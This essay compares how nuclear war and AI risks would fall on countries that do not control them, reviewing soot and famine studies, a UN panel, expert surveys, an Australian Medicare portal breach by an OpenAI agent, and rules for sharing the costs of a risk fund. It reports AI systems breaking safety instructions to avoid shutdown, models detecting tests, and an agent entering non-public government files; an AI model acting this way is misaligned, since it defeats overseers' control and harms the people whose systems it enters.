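These results do not fit the claim that nuclear war would harm countries without nuclear weapons more than countries with them. The bombs would kill people mainly in the warring states and their allies. The soot would damage farming most in the north, where the growing season is already short and where most nuclear-armed states are. India, Pakistan and Israel are further south, so the soot would damage their farming less.

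The United States, Russia and China would each lose around half their food or more after an India-Pakistan war that produced 16 million tonnes of soot. Their nuclear weapons would not prevent these losses, or give them any more control than Brazil would have over Indian or Pakistani launch decisions. Every nuclear-armed state is exposed in this way to wars between other countries.

Argentina, Australia and New Zealand are among the countries that often do best in these studies, and none of them has nuclear weapons. They are in the southern hemisphere, which receives slightly less smoke, and they normally export a lot of food. Australia's result depends heavily on wheat, which would supply almost half its calories if trade stopped. In the model, Australian wheat grew about as well as before, or better. That result comes from a single crop model, so Australians shouldn't rely on it too much.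 Xia and her colleagues also expect that Australia and New Zealand would receive many refugees.

Latitude and dependence on imports predict hunger better than whether a country has nuclear weapons. Poverty matters too, but mainly if some trade continues. Japan could outbid Yemen for wheat if food prices tripled, but its money would not help if nobody sold any, and it normally grows less than 40% of the calories it consumes. The 2022 study, which assumes that trade stops, finds severe effects in African and Middle Eastern countries. The National Academies cite analyses in which trade continues and northern losses spread to the Global South, doing most harm in countries that are already poor and short of food.

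The evidence supports the claim that a large nuclear war would harm almost every country. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 3.4 billion people in 2010. Even if all of them went without food, about two billion of the 5.34 billion people without food after the largest modeled war would live in other countries.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Most studies find that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they differ on how much soot a nuclear war would put there. According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have generally doubted it.

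In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire and smoke from a nuclear explosion over an urban area. They used the result to estimate the effects of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons, and concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Alan Robock, a co-author of the 2022 famine study, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had modelled a suburb, which has less to burn than a dense city. They also objected that the simulated air was dry and too windy, and that the simulation covered only 40 minutes. A later simulation by the Los Alamos group, with far more fuel, did produce a firestorm.

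The National Academies review much of the physical evidence behind the dispute:

- **Fuel.** Smoke rises higher when there is more to burn. The firestorm after the bombing of Hamburg in 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9–12 km. But the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area of the one at Hiroshima, possibly because there was less fuel and hills shielded some buildings from the heat.
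- **Moisture.** When water vapour in the plume condenses, it releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. The same water can also wash soot out of the air, and nobody knows how much it would remove.
- **Composition.** Black carbon absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises. Some simulations of nuclear war assume that all the smoke is black carbon. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 behaved as if it contained only about 2.5%, yet it still climbed from 14 km to 30 km in about two months.

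The Australian fires also provide a rough test of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee estimated that they produced 7.5 million tonnes of smoke particles, give or take 5 million, and that about 1.1 million tonnes, give or take 0.9 million, reached the stratosphere. Dividing the central estimates gives about 15%, while the committee's own calculation, which allows for the wide errors in both, gives 28%, give or take 27 percentage points. The fires show that large amounts of smoke can reach the stratosphere, but the errors are too large to show which side is right about cities.

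The 2022 study's estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. If only a tenth of the soot in the 47-million-tonne scenario did, the outcome would be close to the 5-million-tonne scenario. The number of people without food would fall from 2.5 billion to about 255 million, which would still be an unprecedented famine.

Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in doubting nuclear winter. If even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, a threat to strike first becomes less credible, and so do some of the reasons for building more weapons. He also criticises the laboratories for not working with civilian scientists, who often learn of the research only when the laboratories present or publish it. These are fair points, but they aren't evidence about how high smoke rises. The laboratories' results also differ. Benjamin Wagman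 and colleagues at Livermore found that weak fires had negligible effects on the climate, but that the effects grew as the fires became more intense.

The National Academies' review has a similar conflict of interest, since its contract came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, at the review's launch the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. But the committee did not endorse the laboratories' conclusions either. It did no modelling of its own and, according to Ross, mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible.

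Several kinds of research could narrow the dispute:

- surveys of how much material would burn in likely target cities
- measurements of the soot from real fires in built-up areas
- fire simulations that include moisture and continue until the fires go out, with atmospheric models that then follow the smoke for weeks
- comparisons in which several climate, crop and economic models start from the same war

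The National Academies recommend a large programme of such comparisons. Ross mentions one that has begun, a project at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria on food shortages after nuclear war. Better models still couldn't predict which targets a government would choose or whether its neighbours would keep selling grain.

### The UN scientific panel

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create an independent panel to examine the effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution as part of a coalition of 48 countries, according to *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The United Nations published its last broad study of the subject in 1988.

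Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel. China voted in favour, and the other five nuclear-armed states abstained. France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, but none did.

The Secretary-General appointed the UN panel's 21 scientists in July 2025. Its chair is Ana María Cetto Kramis, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to TWAS, an international science academy. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* sets out the panel's mandate, which covers local, regional and worldwide effects over days, weeks and decades. The subjects include climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the economy. On radiation, the mandate is broader than that of the National Academies,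 which excluded fallout.

The timetable is tight:

- According to Onmanorama's *UN panel to examine effects of nuclear war* (2025), the first meeting was due in September 2025.
- The panel has seven working groups and meets every three months, as The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reports.
- On 30 April 2026, it consulted governments, scientists and campaigners at the NPT review conference in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference* (2026).
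- It has to finish its report by autumn 2027, for the General Assembly's 82nd session.

The UN General Assembly also told the panel to commission studies, including modelling where appropriate. The panel's members are volunteers with about two years to work, so they will probably rely mostly on existing research. The most useful study they could commission would compare several models and give results for each country, with and without trade. Governments such as Kenya's or Bangladesh's could use it to decide how much grain to store, without having to choose between estimates from American universities and those from American weapons laboratories.

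Current evidence does not show that nuclear war would cause human extinction. Even the worst scenario in the 2022 study leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion people. The panel's deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, told reporters that he hopes to influence nuclear-armed states by showing that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". If the panel claimed this without much better evidence, it would give France, Russia and Britain an easy reason to dismiss the rest of its report.

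## What countries that do not control AI are exposed to

Researchers estimating the harm from a nuclear war can use evidence from two bombed cities and more than 2,000 test explosions. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so estimates of what it could do to countries that don't control it rest on small incidents, laboratory results and forecasts. Writers on AI risk often fail to distinguish between these kinds of evidence, although some deserve much more trust than others.

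### What has happened and what experts expect

Some harms from AI are already on record, though none comes close to a global catastrophe. The United Nations scientific panel cites researchers who found 82 deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes) of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024. It also cites an estimate that people had turned pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexual images. Criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

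For larger harms, the evidence is mostly opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who in late 2025 rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. Assuming nobody takes extra precautions, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

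If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but it can't be lower than 21.5%, the experts' figure for dangerous AI capabilities alone. Such high figures are less surprising given how low the threshold is. A loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, counts as a catastrophe, as would a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

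The study doesn't compare countries either. Its experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for acting. But the study treats the general public as one group, whether they live in the United States or Malawi.

### Six routes to harm

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives more specific reasons to expect unequal harm. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, is about AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people, which Abungu and colleagues expected within five to ten years. In five of the six routes to harm they describe, this AI would worsen a weakness that many countries in the Global South already have.

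| Route | Existing weakness | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Reliance on cheap labour and exports | Plausible theory, mixed early data |
| Armed conflict | Frequent wars, foreign arms supplies | Military use observed, worse wars forecast |
| Authoritarian rule | Weak courts, regulators and civil society | Strong for surveillance, weak for longer-lasting regimes |
| Manipulation | High trust in technology, less schooling | Strong in experiments, weak on differences between countries |
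| Cultural subordination | Dominance of Western culture | Strong for bias in models, weak for lasting effects on cultures |
| Loss of control | None specific to these countries | Laboratory signs and small incidents, catastrophe forecast |

Many poorer countries sell goods and services abroad because their workers cost less, and a company that can automate the work has less reason to send it overseas. Abungu and colleagues expect call centres and IT services to suffer first, followed by manual work as robots improve. They rely mainly on economists' theoretical work, and the early data are mixed. The United Nations panel reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. It also cites International Monetary Fund research that found fewer jobs exposed to AI in poorer economies.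 Losing even those jobs could do serious damage, because a small part of the workforce can earn a lot of a country's foreign currency, as call-centre workers do in the Philippines.

Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die, and would let small groups carry out large attacks. They say militias could get these weapons without building advanced AI themselves, because foreign powers arm the sides they favour. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, face accusations of supplying factions in Sudan. Armies already use AI to help select targets, but the paper doesn't show that this has made wars more frequent or more deadly. The UN panel could not examine the question because its mandate excludes military uses.

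The evidence on authoritarian rule is better, at least for surveillance. Abungu and colleagues cite reports of governments using AI to monitor journalists, activists and politicians in countries such as Uganda and Zimbabwe, where courts and campaign groups may be too weak to stop them. AI might also keep such governments in power for longer, for instance by carrying out orders to attack protesters that people might refuse, but this is still only a forecast. Because these harms come from people's own government, giving that government more say over AI at the UN would not protect them.

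AI can persuade people. The United Nations panel cites experiments in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The evidence that people in poorer countries are easier to manipulate is much weaker. Abungu and colleagues infer this from surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did, and from research linking education to resistance to false information. Neither shows that a chatbot would persuade people in poorer countries more easily. The panel's most dramatic example is from Romania, a European Union member, where the constitutional court annulled a presidential election because of digital interference. Experts disagree about how much AI contributes to such cases.

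Language models are trained on internet text that overrepresents some parts of the world, so cultural bias in them is easy to find. The United Nations panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" and "smallpox" into "syphilis", and a clinic that relied on it could kill a patient. These errors don't establish the larger claim that AI will subordinate whole cultures. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would change a model's basic values, but systems designed for local conditions can at least work better. The panel cites an AI assistant in one country's national health app that was 93% accurate in first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product.

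The last route is that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and resists their attempts to stop it. Abungu and colleagues don't identify any weakness that would make this worse in the Global South, but they argue that it would be especially unjust for people there to die because of a technology that others built and mainly benefited from. The UN panel supports part of the argument, since it found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, but the claim that this would lead to mass death is a forecast.

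### Renting AI from someone else

Most of the computing power for AI is in the United States, and a few companies dominate the services that other countries rent. According to the United Nations panel, the three largest providers have over 60% of the world market both for cloud computing and for access to AI models over the internet.

If a hospital in Nairobi rents an American AI model, the supplier decides when to change the model, what it will refuse to do and how much effort to put into its Swahili. The panel describes such customers as "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". The supplier or its government might also cut them off. In 2026, the US administration temporarily restricted access to advanced models, which led to calls in India to develop Indian models faster.

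Most governments can't properly check the AI systems they rent. The United Nations panel explains that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Developers' tests may also miss local problems, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The Ethiopian government, for example, would need its own tests in Amharic. According to the UN trade and development agency, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI, and less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

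The shortage of expertise is probably easier to fix than the shortage of compute. A few dozen specialists cost far less than a frontier data centre, though they would still need a developer's permission to inspect a closed model. Abungu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil's data protection authority had come close to doing so that July, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. The order was temporary, but it suggests that a middle-income country with a large market has some power over a foreign developer.

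### Who gets the strongest cyber defences

AI can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets the best models first. In April 2026, frontier developers and large technology and financial institutions began using unreleased models to look for flaws in widely used software. The United Nations panel reports that the models found many flaws within weeks, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

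Developers gave access to these models to what the panel calls "a select coalition of global organizations and core launch partners" instead of releasing them to the public. The panel names no countries, so it is unclear from its report whether the coalition included any government or bank in Africa or Latin America.

The panel's best evidence of the effect comes from Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, it fixed 423, 14 to 21 times as many. These figures count repairs and do not show how many attacks were prevented. The panel gives no figures for attacks on organisations outside the coalition.

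Restricting the models probably reduces misuse for a while, and outsiders get some of the benefit, because anyone can install the repaired version of Firefox for free. They get much less help with software that only one country or company uses, such as a tax system or a bank's payment platform. Suppose a restricted model could find ten serious flaws a month in such a platform, and criminals obtain an equally good model after a year. A bank with early access could have repaired 120 flaws by then, while a bank without access would start looking on the same day as the criminals.

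Slow software updates add to the danger. The United Nations panel reports that one model found reliable ways to exploit publicly disclosed flaws in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers. An office that takes six months to install updates could therefore be less safe after a wave of published repairs than before.

### The Australian health portal

Australia is rich, has its own AI Safety Institute and is a close ally of the United States. Even so, it only learned that an American company's AI had entered one of its government systems because the company sent an email.

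In June 2026, OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself, by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

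- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal early in the morning, when it is still 18 June in the United States.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email.
- **19 September:** The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

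OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The government then took another nine days to tell the public, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did on 24 September, Australian time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical counterparts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

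The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". By comparison, a 2024 cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed the details of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

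More worryingly, Australia's own systems did not detect the agent. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

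Australia's remedies were mostly political. Kwon apologised at the hearing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government set up a task force and a forensic investigation. In October, it was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. It planned to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting rule, and it told New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, much faster than the 83 days it had taken before. But OpenAI had set that standard itself and could have changed it.

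Australia's wealth helped it after the incident but gave it no control over the agent. The government could call on the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, and OpenAI cared enough about its standing in Australia to fly a senior executive to Sydney. The company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. An agency in a poorer country that received such a notice might have nobody who could check it.

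### Whether present harms can be existential

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Singh and Vale argue that some populations already face existential harm from AI. They reason that because societies are unequally exposed and vulnerable, a shock that one absorbs could destroy another. Their examples are weapons that the North develops and uses in the South, the loss of outsourced jobs, and the damage from mining and electronic waste. They consider these risks as large and as morally significant as the ones that worry people who write about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

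Singh and Vale also challenge the usual view with a category from Nick Bostrom, who counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is flawed beyond repair. They think this should include a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence but has ruined ecosystems and vulnerable populations living in misery. They suspect that superintelligence gets more attention than these harms partly because it is easy to picture, would arrive suddenly and appeals to our pride in human ingenuity.

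The essay starts from the sound premise that a people can lose almost everything while humanity carries on, as the islanders of Bikini lost their atoll. But its examples don't show AI doing anything on that scale. A 2012 report it cites on civilian deaths was about drones that people flew by remote control. Its evidence on jobs is mostly predictions from 2020 and 2021 that chatbots would replace call-centre workers in places such as the Philippines, where the industry kept hiring for several years. Mining and electronic waste do serious damage, but most of that damage comes from phones, computers and other electronics that have little to do with AI.

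The usual reply to Singh and Vale is that losing control of very capable AI would threaten everyone, so all states have the same interest in preventing it. In a United Nations press release (2026), Maria Ressa, co-chair of the scientific panel, speaks of risks to "our species". Her co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says there is currently no scientific guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm by itself.

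The arithmetic that seems to support this reply depends on a probability nobody can test, whereas a polluted river or a lost job can be observed. Saeri and colleagues mention a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. With eight billion people alive, that is 240 million deaths in expectation, far more than anything Singh and Vale describe. Someone who thought the true figure was 0.001% would expect 80,000.

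States can share a danger without having the same interest in avoiding it. If an American company releases a risky model and nothing goes wrong, most of the profit stays in the United States. Malawi runs the same risk of extinction for a much smaller share of the gains, so it has reason to want more caution than the United States does, unless it expects the model to bring cheap medicine or better harvests.

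Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should work on both kinds of risk. Limited money and staff will sometimes force them to choose, but some measures help with both. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly would have helped Australia with a minor breach, and it could also give early warning of an AI system that its developers were struggling to control.

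### Where the harm may not be unequal

The United Nations panel describes the Global South as "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities", but a country can be very vulnerable to a failure and hardly exposed to it. The panel's evidence is also uneven. It says earlier that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI, but the only source it cites for this is a multilingual dataset of stereotypes, which has no obvious bearing on that claim.

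Countries with little digital infrastructure are probably less exposed to some failures. A quarter of the world's population is offline, and a clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to a cyberattack. But these countries miss out on many of the benefits of digital technology, and their protection shrinks as they connect. Partly connected countries may be worst off, where most people already depend on one digital payment system but nobody has yet paid for a backup. Being offline would not protect a country from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

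Cheap and open models could narrow the gap between countries. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't withdraw the service. The United Nations panel reports that developers in the Global South have adapted such models to predict crop yields and read medical images. A bank outside the coalition could use one to look for flaws in its software.

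Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. According to the panel, small open models can already match the most advanced ones at persuasion after some extra training. Hacking ability may spread in a similar way. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. If open models reach that level too, a bank in Nairobi and the criminals trying to hack it will get the same tool at about the same time, and the bank will need staff who know how to use it.

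## Deciding who should pay

A country endangered by someone else's weapons or AI can ask for help protecting itself, but governments then have to agree on who pays. The money might pay for prevention, such as inspections and crisis hotlines, or for protection, such as grain stores and backup payment systems. After the nuclear tests, tribunals could start from the harm already done to land and people's health, but governments need some other rule for dividing the costs of a fund for catastrophes that have not happened.

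### Three rules for dividing the cost

Writers on climate justice have argued mostly about three rules, all of which could apply to nuclear weapons and AI:

- Those who create the risk pay. A state with hundreds of missiles on alert, or with companies that train frontier models, would pay more than a state with neither.
- Those who benefit pay. They would include Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for its defence, and the shareholders and customers of AI companies.
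- Those who can afford it pay, whatever part they played.

Charging states for the risk they create encourages caution, since they can cut their bills by reducing the danger. But somebody has to measure the danger, and some of the states creating it, such as Pakistan and North Korea, are poor. Charging by benefit would include countries and firms that gain from dangerous activities others carry out, though the gains from an AI model that thousands of banks and hospitals use would be hard to trace. Charges based on income are the easiest to calculate, but they give nobody a reason to be careful.

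The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1999 that the rich industrial countries should bear the initial costs of dealing with climate change, whether one looked at who had contributed most to the problem, who could best afford to pay, or what the poorest needed for a decent minimum. For nuclear weapons and AI, these rules point to different countries. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, would owe more than Switzerland, which has none, if countries paid according to their contribution to the risk, but less if they paid according to what they could afford.

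The UN already combines payment by income with something like payment by risk. Members pay for its regular budget roughly in proportion to their income, with a ceiling of 22% that only the United States reaches. For peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council, who are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, pay a surcharge because of their special responsibility for peace. This raises the American share to about 26%. The UN Charter obliges members to pay, but the United States has often paid late or less than its full share.

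### Exposing people to danger without their consent

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. She has lost nothing, yet most people would say he wronged her.

Philosophers disagree about why exposing someone to a risk can wrong them. Claire Finkelstein argues that the exposure is itself a harm, because people have an interest in being safe as well as in staying unhurt. Stephen Perry doubts that a mere chance of harm is a harm. John Oberdiek thinks the risk wrongs a person by reducing her freedom, since it removes safe options she could otherwise have chosen, whether or not she notices.

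Driving puts other people at risk without their consent, so a rule against imposing any such risk would forbid it. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested judging risks by whether people impose similar ones on each other. Drivers expose one another to about the same danger, but someone who stores explosives in a residential street exposes the neighbours to a danger they do not impose in return. In 2003, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that each person has a right not to be put at risk, which others may override only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

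Russia and the United States expose each other to roughly equal risks of nuclear war. Both also endanger Kenya, which poses no nuclear threat to either. AI is less clear, because Kenyans use American models and may gain a lot from them. But they have no say in how much danger to accept in return.

If exposing people to a risk is itself a wrong, the duty to address it begins before any harm occurs. Paying early also has practical advantages. Suppose a technology gives a country a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100 billion. A state that promised to pay afterwards would have about a 90% chance of paying nothing over a century, and after a nuclear war it might be unable to pay. Paying the expected loss in advance would give the country $100 million a year, which it could spend on protecting itself.

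Under international law, states mostly have to pay for the risks they create only after damage occurs. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid it C$3 million in 1981, but paid nothing to the countries the satellite had flown over on earlier orbits.

Money does not make up for the lack of consent. The man with the revolver would not have put things right by leaving $50 on the stranger's bedside table, because she might have refused the deal. A country in danger may want information, precautions and a say in the decision, even if somebody pays for its grain stores.

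### Three states and a fund of $1,000 million

Three invented states want to set up a fund of $1,000 million. Ardia has the most missiles and the largest AI industry. Belmora is poorer and has a smaller arsenal. Corvia is rich and has neither weapons nor AI developers, but it creates a small share of the risk by making parts for the AI chips the other two use. Each state's share measures how much of the danger it creates, not how much it would suffer.

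| | Ardia | Belmora | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of income | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Payment by risk ($ million) | 600 | 350 | 50 |
| Payment by income ($ million) | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Equal mix ($ million) | 450 | 275 | 275 |

Corvia would press for each state to pay in proportion to the risk it creates. Ardia and Belmora would press for payment in proportion to income, which would save them $300 million and $150 million respectively. Each state can present its interest as a principle. Corvia can argue that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. Belmora can argue, with some justification, that a state with a fifth of the income should not pay over a third of the bill. Ardia is too rich to argue that it cannot afford to pay, so it would probably claim that its missiles protect everyone.

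In a vote, payment by income would win by two to one. But Corvia would then have to provide half the money, and if it refused, the fund would be $500 million short. The equal mix is an obvious compromise, though there is no particular reason to weight the two rules equally. If *w* is the weight on risk, Corvia pays 500 − 450*w* million dollars, so raising *w* by 0.1 cuts its bill by $45 million. Under the equal mix, Corvia still pays the least relative to its income. It pays $5.5 million for each percentage point of the three states' combined income that it has, compared with $13.75 million for Belmora and $15 million for Ardia.

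If countries pay by risk and the total is fixed, one country's bill can rise because another has become safer. Suppose Ardia takes half its missiles off alert, and everyone agrees that this halves the risk it creates. Its share falls from 60 parts in 100 to 30 parts in 70, and its bill falls to $429 million. Belmora's bill then rises from $350 million to $500 million, and Corvia's from $50 million to $71 million, although the risk they create hasn't changed. Charging $10 million for each part of the risk would avoid this. Ardia would pay $300 million and the others would pay the same as before. The fund would shrink to $700 million, which seems reasonable if there is less danger.

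### Jones's argument from climate change

All this assumes that the three states can agree on the risk shares. Climate negotiators can come much closer to measuring such shares, which is one reason to be careful about applying their arguments here.

In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (2023), the legal scholar Natalie Jones argues that leaving global justice out of the study of catastrophic risk is unfair and also distorts the analysis. Her title refers to the astronomer Martin Rees's interest in how individuals could cause a catastrophe by accident or malice. She accepts that these dangers matter, but thinks researchers also need to ask who profits from the systems that produce a risk, who suffers, and who would pay for the remedy.

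Climate change is her main example. She criticises several writers on catastrophic risk, including Toby Ord, for describing it as the sum of everyone's small choices, which suggests that everyone should cut back and nobody in particular owes anything. But the United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions from 1751 to 2017, the European Union and Britain another 22%, and all of Africa about 3%. From 1990 to 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%.

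Jones adds that a remedy that ignores justice can hurt poor people. Dams built for clean electricity have driven people from their homes, and using crops for fuel has raised food prices. Ignoring justice may do even more harm politically. In her account, rich governments played down their responsibility from the start, poorer countries refused to accept cuts without help, and about 30 years of disagreement followed.

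Her figures for responsibility rely on the fact that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so one can add up the tonnes and calculate shares. Nobody can count the probability that a warhead adds in the same way, because it depends on whether the missile is on alert, how good the warning system is and who the enemy is. Shares of nuclear risk may also add up to more than 100%. If either India or Pakistan gave up its weapons, there could be no nuclear exchange between them, so one could attribute the whole of that risk to each country.

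Counting warheads instead would give precise bills that poorly reflect risk. Russia would pay about $445 million of a $1,000 million fund and the United States $414 million, while India and Pakistan together would pay $30 million. Yet a war between India and Pakistan could leave hundreds of millions of people without food. Counting compute has a similar flaw for AI, because weather forecasting uses compute too, and a small open model without safeguards could be more dangerous than a large model with good ones. Negotiators could still charge a fee for each warhead on high alert or each very large training run, but they would have to defend it as workable, since it would not measure anyone's share of the blame.

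The climate example also differs from nuclear risk in who would be harmed. Jones describes rich countries as causing most of the warming while being less vulnerable to many of its effects, whereas the nuclear famine models suggest that Russia, China and the United States would be among the worst affected by a distant nuclear war. That weakens the claim that these countries are protecting themselves at others' expense, but they are still responsible, just as a drunk driver is still responsible even though he might die in the crash.

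The political lesson carries over better, although one case can't prove it, and the fossil fuel industry had its own reasons for delay. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, offers some support. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to help them do it. Those members owe contributions based on the UN's scale of payments, and the fund has received more than $4 billion. Every state has joined the treaty. But companies had found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, while nuclear arsenals have no obvious substitute.

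### What states owe under climate law

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share a duty to act, but how much each owes depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. The principle combines paying according to risk with paying according to income but doesn't specify how much weight each should get, which probably helped 197 parties to accept it.

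The convention put the principle into practice with a list of countries. Jones explains that Annex I named the industrial countries of the time, including the former Soviet states, and that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits only for them. China, Brazil and South Africa then grew quickly but stayed off the list. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a plan, and many poorer countries make part of theirs conditional on outside help. The NPT has a similar problem, because it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A nuclear or AI fund would do better to set contributions with a formula that members recalculate every few years.

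Developed countries have a legal duty under the convention and the Paris Agreement to provide climate finance. However, they owe it as a group, and neither treaty sets an amount for any one country, so a government that pays very little can claim that other countries are responsible for the shortfall.

### The loss-and-damage fund

Even that loose duty does not clearly cover repairing damage. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), but contributions are voluntary. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) traces the fund to earlier, unsuccessful calls for "climate reparations".

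By mid-November 2026, the fund had not paid out any money, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The amounts available shrink at each step from promise to cash:

- 27 countries had pledged $822 million by March 2026, and grant contributions came to $630 million, as Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million* reports.
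- The fund had actually received less than $500 million by July, according to Brandon Wu of the charity ActionAid USA, whom Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) quotes.
- The board has allocated $342 million to its first round of grants. FRLD (2026) reports that 119 countries asked for about $2.8 billion, eight times as much.

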